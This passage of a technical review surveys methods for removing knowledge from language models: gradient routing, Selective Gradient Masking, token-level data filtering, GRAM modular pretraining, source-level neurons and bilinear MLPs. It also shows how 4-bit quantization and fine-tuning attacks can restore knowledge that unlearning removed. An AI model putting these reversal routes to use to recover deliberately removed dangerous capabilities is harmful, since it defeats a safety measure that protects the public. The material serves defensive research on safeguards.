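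Designing the units out may help too. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that, during training, the gate in gated attention weakens the gradients that flow through the values of sink tokens. In a standard model, gradients from nearly every text pass through the same first token, so gating might remove one way that unlearning can affect unrelated texts. This is only an inference, and the closest evidence comes from a pruning experiment, not an unlearning one, in which removing gpt-oss-20b's super experts barely hurt its performance.

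There appears to be no published test of whether models without sinks or outliers unlearn more cleanly. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because Park and colleagues have released their code and checkpoints. A researcher could remove the same facts from a standard model and an outlier-free one trained on the same data, stop both at the same rise in forget loss, and compare the damage to their knowledge of related and unrelated subjects. The outlier-free model should do much better, especially on unrelated subjects, if high-magnitude units are the main obstacle, and about as well as the standard model if the obstacle is sharing across whole representations.

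### Changes too small to survive rounding

Developers usually keep weight changes small to spare a model's other abilities, but a small change can disappear when someone quantizes the model. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this with the width of a rounding interval. If a block of weights runs from $w_{\min}$ to $w_{\max}$ and each weight gets $N$ bits, the width is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

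A weight that moves by much less than the interval width $\Delta$ will probably round to the same value as before. Suppose the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08 and unlearning moves each by 0.0005. With 8 bits, the intervals are 0.000625 wide and about 80% of the weights land in a new one. With 4 bits, the intervals are 0.01 wide and the share falls to 5%. One large weight widens the intervals for all the weights that share its scale. If the range runs from −0.83 to 0.83, about 0.5% of the weights land in a new interval with 4 bits.

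This can't be the whole explanation, because a weight that crosses into a new interval moves by the interval's full width. If 20 weights each rise by 0.0005, on average one of them will cross and rise by 0.01, the same total. Rounding therefore makes a small update noisy and uneven, and erases it only if hardly any relevant weights cross.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantizing an unlearned model can bring back the forgotten knowledge, across several quantization techniques and precision levels. Some newer methods resist this better. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) preserved forgetting after 4-bit quantization on a benchmark built from books, but some of the material returned on one built from news.

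Remedies for outliers can make rounding more likely to erase an edit. SmoothQuant enlarges the weights that multiply an outlier activation, which can widen the rounding intervals for other weights. A rotation spreads an edit to one weight across thousands, so an edit of 0.064 that would easily survive 4-bit rounding becomes a change of 0.001 to each of 4,096 weights.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes using a large learning rate on the weights that matter most for the forget set. Larger steps are more likely to survive rounding but also more likely to disturb critical units, since training only super weights at a high learning rate ruined OLMo-1B. Freezing the critical units and taking larger steps elsewhere might prevent this damage while still letting the changes survive rounding, but it would not protect the directions that ordinary texts share. A developer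 who releases a model's weights should test whether the forgetting holds at 4 bits, because anyone who downloads the model can quantize it.

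## Whether separation has to be built in during training

Every removal method described so far starts with a trained model and depends on how well training happened to separate the capability from everything else. A developer can instead choose before training where the model will store a capability, then delete that part afterwards. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this has worked about as well as never training on the unwanted material. However, the developer has to label that material before training, and anything it shares with other subjects stays in the model.

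### Gradient routing and absorption

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of those changes, depending on the text. They replace a layer's activations $x$ with

$$x' = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(x)$$

where $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and "stop" keeps a value unchanged but lets no gradient pass back through it. Since $x'$ always equals $x$, the model's prediction stays the same. The gradient, however, can only pass back through entries where the mask is 1, so the developer controls which parts of the model learn from which text.

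In one test, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and used this mask wherever the next token was "California". In layers 6 to 18, the gradient for those tokens could pass only through coordinate 0 of the residual stream. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed only "California".

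They call this effect absorption and suggest that it has three steps. First, routing a few examples creates features in the chosen part of the model that are useful for a broader topic. Those features then help to predict related text that was not routed. Finally, because the model already predicts that text fairly well, training on it does little to build the same features elsewhere. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If the features in the chosen part raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient is a ninth as large.

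Absorption is useful because labels are never complete. Cloud and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to model stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of this ability than training from scratch without the labeled stories did. However, the method also worsened performance on the other stories, and more so as more text was routed.

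Their largest test separated the capability less cleanly. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, which makes perplexity about seven times as high. The model had evidently come to use those neurons for general text too. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After some retraining on two virology documents as well, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

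This model never had to work without the reserved neurons during training, so it could come to depend on them for anything, perhaps including the kind of constant that massive activations supply. The research agenda *Selective modularity* recommends occasionally training the model with the reserved part switched off, which reduces the damage when the developer deletes that part.

### Selective Gradient Masking

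Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made this a standard part of the procedure. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), has five steps:

1. Reserve a small part of every transformer block. In their main model, this is one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons, or about 1.7% of all weights.
2. On text labeled as the target subject, run the whole model and compute the gradients as usual, then set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved part learns from this text.
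3. On a sample of text that is confidently labeled as something else, switch the reserved part off and train the rest.
4. On all remaining text, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The second step is stricter than the original routing, which blocks the gradient at the MLP's neurons. The MLP's second matrix comes after those neurons, so it still learns from the target text. SGTM prevents this by blocking updates to the weights themselves, which also leaves the gradients for the reserved weights undistorted.

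Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They hid some of the Spanish labels and measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. With 20% of the labels hidden, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish, but after deletion it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leakage of about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

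They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they ran Spanish text through a trained model without masking, it produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text did. The difference was weaker in the other weights, so gradient size alone can't explain why so little leaked.

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the target. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and the strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The researchers converted each loss into a compute penalty, where 95% means that an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 95% less training compute.

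| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The numbers are negative because the compute saved by filtering went to training on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that SGTM had the highest biology loss at any given loss on the other subjects, and a repeat with military topics gave similar results. But a developer who wants to keep medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and harmed the related subjects far less.

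SGTM's deletion was hard to reverse. Full fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text took 350 steps to bring the SGTM model back to the ordinary model's biology loss, the same as for the strict filter. The weak filter took 325 steps and RMU only 50. Part of SGTM's resistance might come from its slightly worse general performance, so the researchers also tested filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. In that comparison, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weak filter, although its biology loss fell faster at first, probably because some of the biology was only superficially removed.

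The default model, however, never learned much biology. Its biology penalty was 85% even before deletion. A looser version, which reserved 256 neurons per block and let biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' second matrices, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version is much more useful to a developer who wants to offer both a full model and a restricted one, but it removes less.

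### Filtering as the standard to beat

Data filtering is the obvious alternative, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that it can work much better than the Wikipedia comparison suggests. They removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. One version keeps the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other doesn't train the model to predict them either, and replaces them in the input with a placeholder.

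Filtering became more effective with scale. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. SGTM's 99% penalty on biology is equivalent to 1/100, although the models and subjects are too different to compare closely. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Filtering was also about ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

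Rathi and Radford are also less worried about bad labels, because a poor classifier can still work if the developer has enough compute and makes it flag more text, even though this removes some harmless material. Shilov and colleagues argue instead that as models get larger, they learn from fewer missed examples and so need better classifiers. Nobody seems to have compared SGTM with token-level filtering on the same data, which would be the best way to settle this.

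### Six models that differ in entanglement

SGTM also made it possible to test whether entanglement itself causes collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia data, using masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They used the masking only to vary how separate biology was from everything else in the model. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods to all six models, without deleting the reserved units.

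To check the separation, they took 1,024 sample texts for each pair of subject areas, averaged each text's final-layer vectors over its tokens and scaled the result to length one. Each text thus became a point, and each subject area a cloud of points. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between the clouds, so a lower score means better separation.
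- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where differences in the shape of the clouds also show up as differences between their averages, then measures the distance between those averages.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. It does this along 512 random directions and averages the results.

All three showed more separation as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. General knowledge and biology's neighbouring subjects also separated, even though masking had treated them alike, but only a quarter to a third as much as general knowledge and biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this, since medical articles contain a lot of unlabeled biology.

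They then unlearned biology with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss most on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third method was RMU. This is how the most separated models compared with the ordinary one at equal forgetting:

| Method | Damage to general knowledge | Damage to related subjects |
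|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear pattern |

The differences under weight divergence regularization are within the margin of error. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that differences on related subjects would be hard to detect. On general knowledge, RMU's results also had an exception, the model with 20% masking, which did as well as the most separated models. The gradient-ascent result is the most convincing, particularly on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the methods trained on or tried to protect.

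This is the best evidence so far that sharing across representations causes collateral damage. If a few critical units caused most of the damage, separating biology from the rest should have made little difference, unless the masking also changed those units.

Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed other properties of the models. The masked models may, for example, have known less biology to begin with. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model of the same size and design had learned biology only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Shallow knowledge may be easier to remove, and a rise of 0.4 in the loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting in models that started at different losses.

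Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the model, so gradient ascent on biology text might have changed mostly the reserved units. If so, the benefit came partly from where the knowledge was stored and partly from how little it shared with the rest of the model. Repeating the experiment with the reserved units frozen during unlearning would help separate these two effects.

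### Larger models and developer interest

The largest test of built-in separation comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each sensitive subject. A layer's MLP output becomes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core MLP, which is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. On virology text, the core and the virology module both help with the prediction. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

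They tested this first on children's stories, with four topics as the removable subjects. The scores are compute ratios, where 0.8 means that the model does as well as an ordinary one did after 80% of its training:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, a separate model for each setting | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
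| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is nearly indistinguishable from filtering here. But fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

The next model had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of training text, compared with 16 billion for everything else. GRAM again came close to filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five. Switching on all four modules at once also worked, although the model had never trained that way. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM's compute ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. But they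 removed the labels at random, and a real classifier would probably miss the most ambiguous texts.

Separate modules don't have to exist during the main training run, as long as the shared weights never learn the sensitive material. A developer can train the core without the sensitive subjects, freeze it, and then train a small low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each subject. In the 800-million-parameter model, this worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when labels were missing.

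GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective with size. The two largest sizes had only one run each. Roland and colleagues point out that the removal scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models still do better than smaller ones on the subjects that were meant to be removed.

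Developers are interested in GRAM but haven't adopted it. AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on the work, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. It adds that none of Anthropic's production models use GRAM and that the company isn't sure any ever will. A July 2026 statement by Anthropic mentions modular training as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer, since a developer could delete the modules before releasing the weights. Basic data filtering, by contrast, is already common at the leading companies, according to Rathi and Radford.

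These experiments don't prove that separation has to be built in during training, because they compare that approach with RMU and MaxEnt, which are easy to reverse, and omit CIR and RepSelect, which resisted attack much better in ordinary models. Applying CIR to the unfiltered 800-million-parameter model, followed by the same fine-tuning attack, would show how much resistance building in separation adds.

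### What stays shared

Deleting a module from GRAM leaves most of the model in place, including the embeddings, attention, normalization and core MLPs. These components serve every subject, so any critical units that general text depends on should be among them. Training the core to work without the modules makes this more likely, though nobody has measured massive activations or attention sinks in these models.

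General skills therefore survive, including those needed for the removed subject. A model that never saw stories about aliens can still predict them fairly well, because they use mostly the same words and plots as other stories. This explains why the score for removed topics is still as high as 0.78 under filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that removal looks better in larger models because more of what those models learn about a subject is specific to it.

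The same limit applies to dangerous capabilities. Cloud and colleagues hope routing can offer a better trade-off than filtering, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science suggests that this harm can be large even when general knowledge is almost unaffected.

### Choosing the target in advance

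SGTM and GRAM both require the developer to choose the sensitive subjects before training. If a new danger becomes apparent later, the model has no module for it. Boglioni and colleagues assigned invented personal details to chosen weights during a later stage of pretraining, so the developer can postpone the choice, but only for material that the model hasn't seen yet.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, prepare a model for the removal of any source, so they don't have to choose a target before training. Each MLP has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 more. Every source gets its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and that set is on only for text from that source. The paper calls the pool neurons "sinks", which are unrelated to attention sinks. Two sources share only one or two pool neurons per layer on average,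 so a single model can keep millions of sources largely apart.

A fact that appears in only one source tends to end up in that source's neurons. The shared neurons are also trained on it, but updates from every other source keep interfering. Once the source's own neurons predict the fact, training does little to reinforce it in the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many sources build up in the shared neurons instead.

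Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of the roughly 6 million articles as a source. To remove an article, they switched off its neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model mostly lost facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of retraining without the article. Gradient ascent instead damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

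This works very well for removing a copyrighted book or someone's personal details, but much less well for removing a capability. Suppose a model learns a dangerous technique from a thousand virology papers. If each paper is a separate source, whatever the papers have in common will build up in the shared neurons, and switching off every paper's own neurons won't remove it. The developer could treat all the virology papers as one source, but would have to decide that before training.

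### Architectures that favor separation

A different architecture might encourage separation without any labels. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, study a simple MLP that multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

This is the gated MLP of most current language models without its SiLU function. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a matrix $Q$ can describe the whole task. Suppose that the correct matrix is made up of independent components with strengths $s_i$. Under idealized training, the learned strength $c_i$ of each component changes as

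$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent that component. No other component appears in the equation. Changing one target strength to zero therefore makes that component fade and leaves the rest alone. The derivation assumes infinitely small training steps, a squared-error loss, small initial weights and a model that has already lined up with the correct components.

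Nema and colleagues tested the idea on a sum of two tasks that share an input:

$$y = x_1^{\top}A\,x_2 + x_2^{\top}B\,x_3$$

They trained a network on the sum, then pruned the neurons that contributed most to the first task. In the bilinear network, they could remove nearly all performance on the first task and keep over 90% of the performance on the second. In an ordinary ReLU network, performance on both tasks fell together because most neurons responded to all three inputs.

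These are tiny algebra problems, and the result depends on the tasks having separate components. In another test, Nema and colleagues made the two tasks identical, and unlearning one halved the strength of their single shared component. Dangerous and ordinary virology probably fall between these two cases.

Gated MLPs behaved much like bilinear ones in that test and kept unrelated tasks apart. But Llama-3.1-8B has gated MLPs, and gradient ascent still damaged its predictions, even on the most distant retained text. So gating alone doesn't protect a language model from a careless unlearning method.
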